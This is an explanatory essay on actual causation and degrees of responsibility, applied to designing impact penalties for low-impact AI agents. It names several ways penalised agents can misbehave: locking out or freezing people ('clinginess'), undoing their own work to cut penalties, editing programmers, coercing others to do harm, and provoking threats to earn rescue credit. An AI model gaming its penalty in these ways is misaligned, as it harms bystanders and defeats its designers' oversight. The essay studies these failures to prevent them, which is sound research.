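# Actual causation and degrees of responsibility as a way to attribute changes in the world to an AI agent

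## Why would a low-impact AI agent need to know what it caused?

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, such as a match and the forest fire it started. It differs from general causation, such as the fact that matches start fires. Philosophers and lawyers had long debated the idea when Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave it a mathematical definition in the early 2000s. Hana Chockler and Halpern soon extended that definition to degrees of responsibility and blame. The theory is relevant to AI safety because a designer who trains an AI agent to do a task would like it to leave the rest of the world alone. One way to encourage this is to penalise the agent for the changes it makes. But people and other agents change the world too, so the designer needs a way to tell which changes the agent caused.

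### The penalty and its baseline

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and training favours behaviour that collects more reward. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a parcel across a storeroom, and a shelf with a vase on it blocks the direct path. The robot can push the shelf aside, which tips the vase off, or go round and lose a point for the delay. The reward doesn't take the vase into account, so the robot pushes the shelf aside.

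An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward in proportion to the changes the agent makes beyond its task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's goal as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R is the impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply the same idea at every time step. The agent receives its task reward minus β · d, where d measures how far the current state has departed from a baseline, which is the state or course of events with which the designer compares the actual one. Suppose a broken vase counts as a departure of 1 and β is 5. Pushing the shelf and breaking the vase now earns the robot 10 − 5 = 5 points, while going round earns 9, so the robot goes round. If the robot earns 50 points for making an omelette, it will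 still break the eggs, because the reward exceeds the penalty.

The scaling factor thus crudely separates intended effects from side effects without anyone having to list them. Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, complains that researchers have left "side effect" vague, and defines it in terms of causation. An agent's side effects are all the outcomes that causally depend on its policy (its rule for choosing actions), except those it intends and the intermediate outcomes they require, such as broken eggs when making an omelette.

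Penalties also reduce useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents built on language models that do favours for one another, sometimes harming an absent team. A penalty on that harm cut its rate among the "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. That penalty targeted a known harm, whereas an impact penalty has to cover changes nobody anticipated, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

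### The visitor arrives

Suppose a visitor in the storeroom also pushes the shelf. The simplest baseline is the starting state, in which the vase stands on the shelf. With this baseline, if the visitor knocks the vase off while the robot is going round, the robot's score drops from 9 points to 4, although the robot never touched anything. If the robot could lock the visitor out and lose only 2 points, it would finish with 7, so training will favour doing so.

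Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, named this behaviour "clinginess" in *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting* (2018). A clingy agent has an incentive to stop other people and agents from changing the world, because it is penalised for their changes too. Turner had proposed penalising an agent for any change to an object unless that change was on a list of permitted changes. This worked well when the agent was alone. In 100 small random gridworlds (simulated floors of square tiles) with moderate sensor noise, the penalised agent caused no side effects, while an ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases. Around other people, the same penalty would give an agent reason to put everything breakable into protective stasis. Turner called the problem "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures", including his own.

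Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour, which they call interference, in a simulation. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. With no penalty, the agent mostly left the dish alone. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three penalties they tried led the agent to knock the sushi off, because the person eating it would have been irreversible and counted against the agent. The third penalty didn't have this effect, but only because it was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

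The natural fix is to compare the world with one in which the agent does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. In the storeroom, if the visitor would have knocked the vase off anyway, the vase is broken in both worlds and the robot gets no penalty. In the sushi simulation, the agent stopped interfering when this inaction baseline was used.

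Penalizing an agent for differences from the world where it does nothing has a well-known defect called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work to reduce the penalty. Suppose an agent's job is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that would smash it. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the agent can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues' agents did this under several versions of the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that some offsetting is desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries ought to close it again.

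The more serious defect for attribution is that the inaction baseline counts people's responses to an agent as the agent's own impact. Suppose the visitor stands quietly until the robot passes, then steps back and shoves the shelf. The vase would have survived if the robot had stayed idle, so the robot gets the full 5-point penalty for the visitor's shove. It can again avoid the penalty by locking the door. Turner's example is a machine that cures cancer. Anything the people it saves later break counts as its impact, so the plan with the lowest penalty might be to cure them and keep them in stasis. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.

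### Turner's dilemma

Turner asked at what point a person could truly say they had not started a small forest fire in California. They might have lit it, talked someone into lighting it, or provoked someone into lighting it without meaning to, though perhaps predictably. They might also have set off a longish chain of events that ended in someone deciding to light it, or contributed only through the butterfly effect. Turner could find no clear difference among these for an agent that foresees everything, since in each case there is a fire only if the agent acts. An agent that is held responsible for all five has reason to take precautions everywhere.

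Later in 2018 Turner tried to isolate the agent's own effects by comparing simulated futures. The analysis assumes that a person and a machine act in the same world and that the machine can identify every other agent and perfectly predict what each would do. If the person and the machine each act only once, comparing the machine's action with inaction is enough. If they act repeatedly, the person will react to the machine, so in the comparison world Turner has the machine do nothing while the person behaves *as if* it had acted. The person's reaction then occurs in both worlds and cancels out.

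Holding the person's actions fixed in the comparison world fails when the agent's actions give the person new options. Suppose the agent slides a vase to the left, where the person can reach it, and the person decides to smash it. In the comparison world the vase never moved, so the same swing misses it and the vase stays intact. The agent is therefore penalized for the smashing, even though the person chose to do it.

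Turner proposed making the comparison one step at a time. For each step of the plan, the method simulates one future in which the machine follows the plan through that step and then stops, and another in which it stops one step sooner. An effect counts against the machine if it occurs in the first future but not the second, and would also occur at the same moment if the machine completed the plan. Without the second condition, a machine that pushes a vase off a table and catches it would be blamed for breaking the vase, because stopping between the push and the catch would break it. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, not the number of people in the room.

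Turner concluded that this stepwise penalty solves clinginess. But the penalty leaves out the person's choices only if they are the same in both simulated futures or absent from both. This assumes in advance that the choices belong to the person, and a machine can exploit that assumption. It can threaten the visitor, or coerce the visitor more directly, into breaking the vase and receive no penalty. Penalizing an agent for other people's acts gives it reason to restrain them, but excusing it from those acts lets it get other people to do its harm. Turner could not find a value-free line between forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint and doing something after which they decide to break it, and became less hopeful that a short formula exists.

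One reader objected to the first half of the dilemma, arguing that freezing people in place is an enormous effect, so an agent penalized for human reactions might learn to avoid undue influence, which would be good. Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without bringing back a strong incentive to offset. I think the objection fails only if such a measure is impossible, and nobody in the exchange showed that. In the storeroom example, the result depends on whether d counts a locked-out visitor. If it counts only vases, the agent gets no penalty for locking the door.

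Krakovna and colleagues also tested a stepwise baseline, adding simulated futures to catch delayed effects such as a vase breaking after the agent sets it on the belt. With this baseline and either of their two finer measures of change, the agent avoided both interference and offsetting. That is encouraging, but the agent had a perfect model of what inaction would lead to, and the person in the sushi world eats whatever arrives and never reacts to the agent. The experiments also do not address Turner's dilemma.

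### The shelf as a causal model

All these schemes ask what would have happened otherwise, and a causal model is a way of writing down the answer. It consists of variables and of equations that say how each variable's value depends on the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives a gentle account of the machinery, and the shelf needs only a little of it. Let R be 1 if the robot pushes and 0 if not, let V do the same for the visitor, and let F be 1 if the vase falls. Either push is enough to bring it down. The model is then:

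- R = U₁
- V = U₂
- F = R or V

The last line makes F equal to 1 when at least one of R and V is 1. The equations determine the values of R, V and F, which are called endogenous variables. U₁ and U₂ are exogenous variables, whose values are set outside the model. They represent whatever leads the robot and the visitor to push. A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables, and it determines the values of all the endogenous ones. In the context where U₁ and U₂ are both 1, the robot and the visitor both push and the vase falls.

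The equations work like assignments in a computer program, with the right-hand side determining the left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that intervening on a variable means setting its value by hand, which overrides that variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. To find out what would have happened if the robot had kept still, we replace R = U₁ with R = 0 and solve the equations again. If someone had instead glued the vase to the shelf, F would be 0, but R and V would stay as they were.

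Intervening to keep the robot still differs from learning that it kept still. Suppose the robot and the visitor both come only on days when the building is open. Learning that the robot was idle then suggests that the building was closed, so no visitor came and the vase is intact. A baseline based on that inference would attribute the visitor's push to the robot. The intervention R = 0 leaves the visitor in the room. Armstrong and Levinstein define their baseline by ordinary conditional probability, for simplicity, but note that a counterfactual supposition may be better for assessing the AI's causal consequences. They also suggest sending the AI's start signal through a noisy gas that could block it by chance, so that the comparison would reflect little besides whether the AI started.

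### Where the but-for test fails

The oldest test for causation now takes one line. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if, without the event, the outcome would not have happened. Halpern traces the idea to Hume and notes that it is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in the law of injuries. Here is what the equations yield for the shelf:

| Robot pushes (R) | Visitor pushes (V) | Vase falls (F) |
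|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows what happened. If either the robot's push or the visitor's is removed, the vase still falls because of the other. Neither push is a but-for cause, so the test attributes the broken vase to neither of them. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that two or more events are each sufficient for the outcome. If the shelf were so heavy that it took both pushes to make the vase fall, the last equation would be F = R and V, and each push would be a but-for cause.

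Comparing the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing is the but-for test applied to the agent, so it fails in the same way. If the robot can foresee that the visitor is about to push, the vase would break even if the robot did nothing. The robot then earns the full 10 points for pushing through, against 9 for going round, so the penalty stops protecting the vase when a second threat appears. Krakovna and colleagues mention a similar case in which a car on a winding road would crash if the driving agent did nothing, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

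The problem gets worse with two AIs. Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that if each AI would take over the whole task if the other failed, each can calculate that its own inaction would change almost nothing. Both then count as having almost no impact, even though together they have a very large one. Designers of robot teams already have to decide how to divide the penalty for joint effects. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers robots whose combined actions do damage in a shared space, and divides the penalty among them according to blame.

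The but-for test, which attributes too little to the robot here, attributed too much to it in the earlier case, where the visitor was reacting. We can model that case by letting R stand for the robot merely rolling past and replacing V = U₂ with V = R, so that the visitor pushes exactly when the robot passes. Only the visitor's shove can topple the vase, so F = V. Setting R to 0 now saves the vase, which makes the robot's passing a but-for cause of the fall. But V = R would also hold for a visitor whom the robot had threatened. A model with only these variables therefore cannot separate the two cases Turner wanted to tell apart, whatever definition of cause we use.

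Overdetermination is the easier problem. Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for question but allow it to be asked under a contingency, which is a changed setting of other variables. Suppose the visitor had not pushed. The vase would then fall if the robot pushed and stand if it did not, so the robot's push counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the visitor's. The definition must limit which contingencies are allowed, or almost anything could count as a cause of almost anything. Successive versions, including the one in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), set different limits.

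## When does an agent's action count as an actual cause?

The three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition share one frame. The candidate cause is an event such as R = 1 (the robot pushes), or several such events together. It is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** the event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** the outcome depends on the event under an allowed contingency. If we change the event and put the contingency in place, the outcome doesn't happen.
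- **AC3:** the event is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

Whether an action counts as a cause also depends on how we describe the outcome. In an example from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005, online copy 2008), heavy rain in April delayed a forest fire from May to June. The rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but it didn't cause there to be a fire, because the forest would have burned anyway. Likewise, a robot that delays the visitor by a minute causes the vase to fall at 12:01 rather than noon, but doesn't cause it to fall. A penalty that compares the world minute by minute would count the delay against the robot, while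 a penalty on broken vases would not.

### The 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions

The versions differ in the contingencies that AC2 allows. The 2001 version comes from an earlier conference paper by Halpern and Pearl with the same title (2001, online copy 2013). It divides the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains the candidate cause and the variables that carry its effect to the outcome. W contains the rest, and a contingency may set these to any values, including ones they didn't have. AC2 then has two parts:

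- **AC2(a):** with W at the contingency's values and the cause changed, the outcome doesn't happen.
- **AC2(b):** with W at the contingency's values and the cause left alone, the outcome does happen, even if we return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

AC2(a) applies the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) is meant to rule out contingencies that interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome.

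In 2003 Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which AC2(b) was too weak. Suppose a prisoner dies if Ann loads Ben's gun and Ben fires it, or if Carl fires his own gun. Ann loads the gun, Ben doesn't fire, and Carl shoots the prisoner. Ann's loading seems irrelevant, yet the 2001 version counts it as a cause, because it lets us suppose that Ben fired and Carl didn't, and then the prisoner dies only if Ann loaded the gun.

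The 2005 version therefore strengthens AC2(b) by requiring that the outcome still happen when we impose only part of the contingency and let the remaining variables follow their equations. If we impose only the part where Carl holds his fire, Ben doesn't fire either, and the prisoner lives even though Ann loaded the gun, so her loading it is no longer a cause.

The 2005 version also has odd results, several of which Halpern collects in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. In one example, due to Livengood, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, and only the votes for the winner are causes of the victory. If there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, the votes for the loser become causes too. This is because eight of the winner's supporters could have voted for the third candidate, making the count 9 to 8 to 2. If one of the loser's supporters had then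 done the same, the election would have been a 9–9 tie, so under this contingency the win depends on that supporter voting for the loser.

Halpern's 2015 version blocks such cases by allowing contingencies only to hold some variables at their actual values. AC2(b) then becomes unnecessary, because if we leave the cause unchanged and hold other variables at their actual values, we get the actual world back.

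In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) summarize the idea by saying that A caused B if A is a but-for cause of B conditional on some other true fact. They admit that holding facts fixed can look ad hoc, but defend it with an example about loans. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a lender's decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To isolate the effect through salary, we use the same operation as AC2, varying gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value.

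A single event that is a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions. The 2015 version is the strictest, since anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause under the other two. It is also the easiest to compute, and recent work such as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on it.

### When both push at once

In the simple shelf model (F = R or V), the 2001 version allows the contingency in which the other push doesn't happen, so each push is a cause.

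Under the 2015 version, we can hold V only at its actual value of 1, so the vase falls whatever the robot does. The robot's push is therefore not a cause by itself, and neither is the visitor's. The two pushes together are a cause, because changing both to 0 keeps the vase from falling and changing only one does not. Halpern calls each push "part of a cause".

With an impact penalty only for whole causes, the robot pushes through, as it did under the but-for test. Penalizing it for parts of causes as well makes it go round. Sander Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, notes that Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause", which would support the broader penalty.

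Distinguishing a whole cause from part of a cause preserves some information. Under the 2015 version, each push is a whole cause if the shelf is so heavy that it takes both to topple the vase, but only part of a cause if the shelf is light enough that either push would topple it. Under the 2001 version, each push is a cause in both cases.

### When one push comes first

Suppose the robot pushes the vase a moment before the visitor does and topples it. The visitor's push would otherwise have toppled it. This is preemption, and the simple model can't represent it because R, V and F are all 1 whether or not the pushes coincide.

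The standard example of preemption comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, and his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had not. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. To capture this, Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. We can do the same for the shelf. Let RT be 1 if the robot's push topples the vase, and VT be 1 if the visitor's push does. The equations for the vase become:

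- RT = R
- VT = V and not RT
- F = RT or VT

The equation for VT reflects the fact that the visitor can't topple a vase that has already fallen. Here is what happened, along with three changes to it:

| | R | V | RT | VT | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot keeps still | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot keeps still, VT held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visitor keeps still | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

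We can now apply the 2015 version to the robot's push:

1. The robot pushed and the vase fell, so AC1 holds.
2. If the robot keeps still and we hold nothing fixed, the visitor topples the vase. The push is not a but-for cause.
3. The visitor's push did not in fact topple the vase, so we may hold VT at 0. If the robot now keeps still, the vase stays up, and AC2 holds.
4. The push is a single event, so AC3 holds. The robot's push is an actual cause.

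There is no such fact for the visitor's push. If the visitor keeps still, RT is still 1 and the vase still falls. Holding other variables at their actual values can't change that, because the actual value of RT is 1. The push is not part of a larger cause either. If removing the push along with other changes would have saved the vase, some or all of those other changes would have saved it on their own, so AC3 rules out the combination as a cause.

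The 2001 version gives the same verdicts but tests them differently. For the robot, we suppose that the visitor didn't push, and the fall then depends on the robot. For the visitor, we suppose that the robot didn't push. The fall then depends on the visitor, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) requires the vase to fall even when we also return VT to its actual value of 0. The vase doesn't fall in that case, so AC2(b) fails.

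One objection is that RT and VT build the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl reply with a version that uses only general rules about time. For the shelf, the rules are that a push topples the vase if the vase has not already fallen, and that a fallen vase stays fallen. No variable records whose push toppled the vase, but the earlier push is still the only one that counts as a cause. However, the real cause can be identified only if some variable's value depends on which event it was. That variable might be the side from which a bullet entered the body in a court case, or a log of when the vase began to tip in the robot's case.

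The same method works when a backup never starts. In Armstrong's example, each of two AIs would take over the whole task if the other failed. A is 1 if the working AI acts, and B is 1 if the standby AI does. Then B = not A, and the task gets done if A or B is 1. The standby did not act, so we can hold B at 0, and then the task gets done only if the working AI does it. The working AI's action is therefore an actual cause. A penalty based on actual causation would apply to it, but one based on an inaction baseline would not.

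### Omissions and normality

Failing to act can also be a cause. In another of Hall's stories, Billy is ill in hospital and his doctor forgets to treat him on Monday, so he is still ill on Tuesday. The doctor's failure to treat him is a but-for cause of his illness on Tuesday, and so a cause under every version. But if the hospital has 100 doctors and the model has a variable for whether each one treats Billy, then the other 99 also caused his illness on Tuesday by not treating him.

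If an impact penalty counts omissions as causes, it loses one advantage of the inaction baseline, which never penalizes an agent for doing nothing. Suppose only the visitor pushes, and the robot could have caught the vase. Let C be 1 if the robot catches it, so that F = V and not C. The robot's failure to catch the vase is then a but-for cause of the fall. A robot penalized for everything it causes, including by omission, has reason to hover over the visitor or lock the door, which is the clinginess problem again.

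In an example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, Billy promises to water Suzy's plant and doesn't, and the plant dies. Vladimir Putin didn't water it either. Halpern and Pearl offer two ways to avoid counting Putin's omission as a cause. We can leave his watering out of the model, or we can keep the variable but forbid the setting in which he waters the plant. Halpern and Pearl leave this choice to the modeller, who must be able to defend it. The modeller can easily defend ruling out Putin, but would find it harder to justify ruling out Suzy's sister, who has a key and came by to check on things.

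Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later replaced the list of forbidden settings with normality, an ordering of possible worlds by how typical they are. To show that an event is a cause, we describe a world in which the event is changed, the contingency is in place and the outcome doesn't happen. They require this world to be at least as normal as the actual one.

In their main example, an assassin decides not to poison Victim's coffee. Bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote, and Victim survives. Most people would say that the antidote had nothing to do with Victim's survival. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, however, the antidote is a cause, because we can imagine that the coffee was poisoned. Under the 2015 version, it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Every version needs the world in which there is poison and no antidote, and that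 world is arguably less normal than the actual one, so with the normality rule the antidote is neither a cause nor part of one.

In a second story, Assassin poisons the coffee only because Bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make Bodyguard look good. Every version of the definition counts the antidote as a cause of Victim's survival, because Victim dies if the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed. But Assassin would not have used the poison without the antidote, so a normality condition excludes that scenario and the antidote no longer counts as a cause. This condition has practical value because a robot that earned credit for rescues could otherwise provoke a threat and then neutralise it.

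Normality also helps determine whether an omission counts as a cause. If robots in this storeroom don't usually catch falling vases, a world in which this one does is less normal than the actual world, so its failure to catch the vase doesn't count as a cause. The failure does count if catching vases is the robot's job. The normality ordering therefore encodes the robot's duties, which someone has to specify.

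The rule can also exclude causes that we want to keep. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) describes a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses their nerve. The trainee's operation surely caused the patient to survive. To show this, we have to imagine that neither of them operated, but a supervisor who lets a patient die is less normal than one who has no need to act. Beckers uses the example against a related condition in definitions by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, but the Halpern–Hitchcock ordering seems just as vulnerable to it. The verdict on the two AIs seems vulnerable too. If a standby system normally works, the world in which neither AI acts is abnormal, so the working AI again doesn't count as a cause.

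### Rival definitions

The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed, is an alternative to the but-for test in law. Under it, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates this into structural equations. An event is a direct cause if the outcome's own equation guarantees the outcome given the event and some other actual facts, but not given those facts alone. An indirect cause is linked to the outcome by a chain of direct causes.

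When the robot and the visitor push at once, each push is sufficient for the vase to fall, so each is a full cause under NESS. When the robot pushes first, a chain runs from its push through RT to the fall, but none runs from the visitor's push, so only the robot's push is a cause. With NESS, we don't need to imagine a contingency in either case.

Chains of direct causes create a problem for NESS. Suppose the robot keeps still and the visitor topples the vase. The robot's stillness left the vase standing, which enabled the visitor to topple it, which made it fall. Each link is a direct cause, so under NESS the robot's stillness caused the fall. Beckers calls it unacceptable to conclude, in the matching case, that Suzy shatters the bottle by not throwing, and adds a counterfactual condition to avoid this. Under this condition, an action is not a cause if an alternative action would have caused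 the same outcome along part of the same route. If the robot had pushed, it would have toppled the vase through RT, which is already on the route from its stillness to the fall, so its stillness is not a cause.

No version of the Halpern–Pearl definition lets causes chain in this way. Another hospital example shows why. One dose of a medicine cures Billy, but two would kill him. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's doctor to withhold a second dose, and withholding it causes Billy to stay alive. But Monday's treatment does not cause Billy to be alive, because his illness was never fatal.

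Beckers's 2021 paper also starts from the NESS idea, and sets out twelve ways of making "sufficient" and "necessary" precise. One is equivalent to the 2015 Halpern–Pearl version, and none is equivalent to the 2001 or 2005 version. This supports the 2015 version without relying on intuitions about examples. But Beckers prefers another of the twelve, which roughly requires that the event and some actual facts guarantee the outcome along a chain of variables, whatever values the variables off the chain take. It also requires that some alternative to the event, with the same facts, fail to guarantee the outcome along any part of that chain.

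This definition and the 2015 version give different results in a case from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders the members to join in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one shot would have killed the victim. Under the 2015 version, only the leader is a cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable". The same problem arises in the storeroom if the robot copies the visitor, so that R = V, and both push. If the visitor had kept still, the robot would have too, and the vase would have survived, so the visitor's push is a but-for cause. If only the robot had kept still, the visitor would have toppled the vase anyway. The pair of pushes fails AC3 because the visitor's push is already a cause on its own. The robot's push is therefore neither a cause nor part of one. A designer who uses the 2015 version with a model this simple would never attribute harm to an agent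 that joins its leader in committing it.

The table shows how the definitions treat this case and several others, without taking normality into account. The sergeant's order comes from a story in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" at a corporal, who obeys the sergeant only when the major is silent.

| Is this a cause? | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 | NESS | Beckers (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
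| The robot's push, when both push at once | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Ann loading the gun Ben never fires | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The antidote, when there is no poison | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| The sergeant's order | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The push of a robot that copies the visitor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The robot's stillness, when the visitor topples the vase | No | No | No | Yes | No |

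Beckers also argues that the 2005 and 2015 versions give inconsistent results when a story changes slightly. In a variant of the prisoner example, Ben fires the gun Ann loaded at the same moment as Carl fires his own. Under these versions, Ann's loading counts as a cause, or at least part of one, if Ben decides independently, but not if he fires because Carl does, even though the same guns fire the same bullets. Under Beckers's definition, Ann's loading is a cause in both cases.

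Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of actual causation. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) proposes another, for models whose equations don't fix every value. Under this definition, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in some structural simplification of the model. Beckers derives the definition from how people use causal statements to communicate and learn a model, rather than from a list of test cases.

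Beckers's 2026 paper gives a reason to distrust such lists. Andreas and Günther have proposed seven definitions, which they sort into three competing types. Beckers proves that the newest is equivalent to one of their earlier ones, and that it can be rewritten to fit all three types. Andreas and Günther also first used the structure of the equations, and later what is normal, to explain why a backup assassin differs from a railway switch that sends a train down one of two tracks that later rejoin. If experts revise their intuitions about the standard examples, agreement with those intuitions is weak evidence for a definition.

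*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the Halpern–Pearl account as still the most influential, but notes that some authors now favour using several notions of actual causation instead of searching for a single one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

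## How are responsibility and blame turned into numbers?

A designer who knows that an event is a cause still has to decide how large the penalty for it should be. When the robot and the visitor push the shelf at the same time, the 2001 version counts the robot's push as a cause, just as it would if the robot had pushed alone. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced this yes-or-no answer with a number from 0 to 1.

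"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" begins with an election between Mr. B and Mr. G. Everyone who votes for Mr. B is a cause of his victory, whether he wins 11–0 or 6–5, but each vote seems to matter less when he wins 11–0.

### Degree of responsibility

An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables whose values we must change before the outcome depends on the event. These changes make up the contingency in condition AC2, so the degree reflects how many changes separate the actual world from one in which the event would be a but-for cause. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0.

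In the 6–5 election, each vote for Mr. B is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch, making the count 6–5, before a remaining vote for Mr. B is decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. At 1001–0 it would be 1/501. People who voted for Mr. G have degree 0 for Mr. B's victory.

If a robot and a visitor both push a shelf that either could topple alone, the fall depends on the robot's push only when we suppose that the visitor kept still. This supposition changes one fact, so the robot's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and so is the visitor's. If the shelf is so heavy that it takes both pushes, the fall depends on each push without any such change, so each has degree 1.

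Suppose we multiply the 5-point penalty for a broken vase by the robot's degree of responsibility. If the robot pushes alongside the visitor, its degree is 1/2, so it earns 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points. Going round earns 9, so the robot goes round, whereas under the but-for test it pushed through. But the penalty shrinks as more agents push. If six agents push at once and any one push is enough, the robot's degree is 1/6 and its penalty is about 0.83. Pushing then earns about 9.17 points, more than going round, so the robot pushes.

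Engineers can use the same number to describe how well a system tolerates faults. A component with degree 1 is critical, while a degree of 1/3 means the system can survive two simultaneous failures. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches how people ordinarily allocate responsibility, but only qualitatively.

### Grades, not shares

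Degrees of responsibility don't divide a fixed total. In the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6, and in the 6–5 election to 6.

Degrees of responsibility can also add up to less than one. For example, suppose Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. In the model that records whose rock hits, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw without our changing anything else, so her degree is 1. However, this requires us to imagine that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, but he misses despite his perfect aim. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw, and that change lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. Billy's degree is 0 either way, so in the second case the degrees add up to only 1/2.

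This makes the numbers an awkward guide to compensation. Suppose the bottle is worth $100, both rocks hit it together, and one rock would have been enough. Suzy and Billy each have degree 1/2, but it doesn't follow that each owes $50. Chockler and Halpern point to the American doctrine of joint and several liability, under which the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each member of the majority in a 100–99 election, even though 99 other people voted the same way. The measure also depends only on the size of the smallest contingency, as Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) note in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov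 Decision Processes*. In the 11–0 election, there are 252 ways to choose the five voters who switch, but the degree would still be 1/6 if there were only one.

The measure also doesn't depend on the size of a contribution. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and either load alone would collapse it. Each person has degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each variable a weight and dividing the event's weight by the sum of that weight and the contingency's weight. With pounds as weights, this gives 9/10 and 1/10. In their version of the example, the porch can hold 999 pounds, and they give each person 1/2. That seems to be a mistake, because removing either load would save the porch, so each person should have degree 1, with or without weights.

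### The 2015 version and team plans

Chockler and Halpern built their measure on the 2001 version. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out that a cause is always a single event under that version. Under the 2015 version, several events can form one cause, and a contingency contains no changes to count.

Halpern therefore adapted the measure, and *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses the adapted version. An event that is part of a cause has degree of responsibility 1/k, where k is the number of events in that cause plus the number of variables we hold fixed. If there are several ways to show that the event is part of a cause, we use the smallest k.

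When both push the light shelf at once, the cause consists of two pushes and we hold nothing fixed, so each push again has degree 1/2. In the 11–0 election a cause consists of six votes, which again gives 1/6. The two measures disagree when the robot pushes first. Its push is a cause by itself, but to show this we must hold VT at 0, the fact that the visitor's push didn't topple the vase. The original measure charges nothing for that, because VT keeps its actual value. The adapted measure counts it, so k is 2. Applying both measures to earlier examples gives these results:

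| Event | Original measure | Adapted to the 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| A vote for the winner at 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The robot's push, when both push at once | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The robot's push, when it pushes first | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ann loading the gun Ben never fires | 1/3 | 0 |
| The push of a robot that copies the visitor | 1/2 | 0 |

The adapted measure thus halves the robot's penalty for a vase it toppled by itself, merely because the visitor was about to push too.

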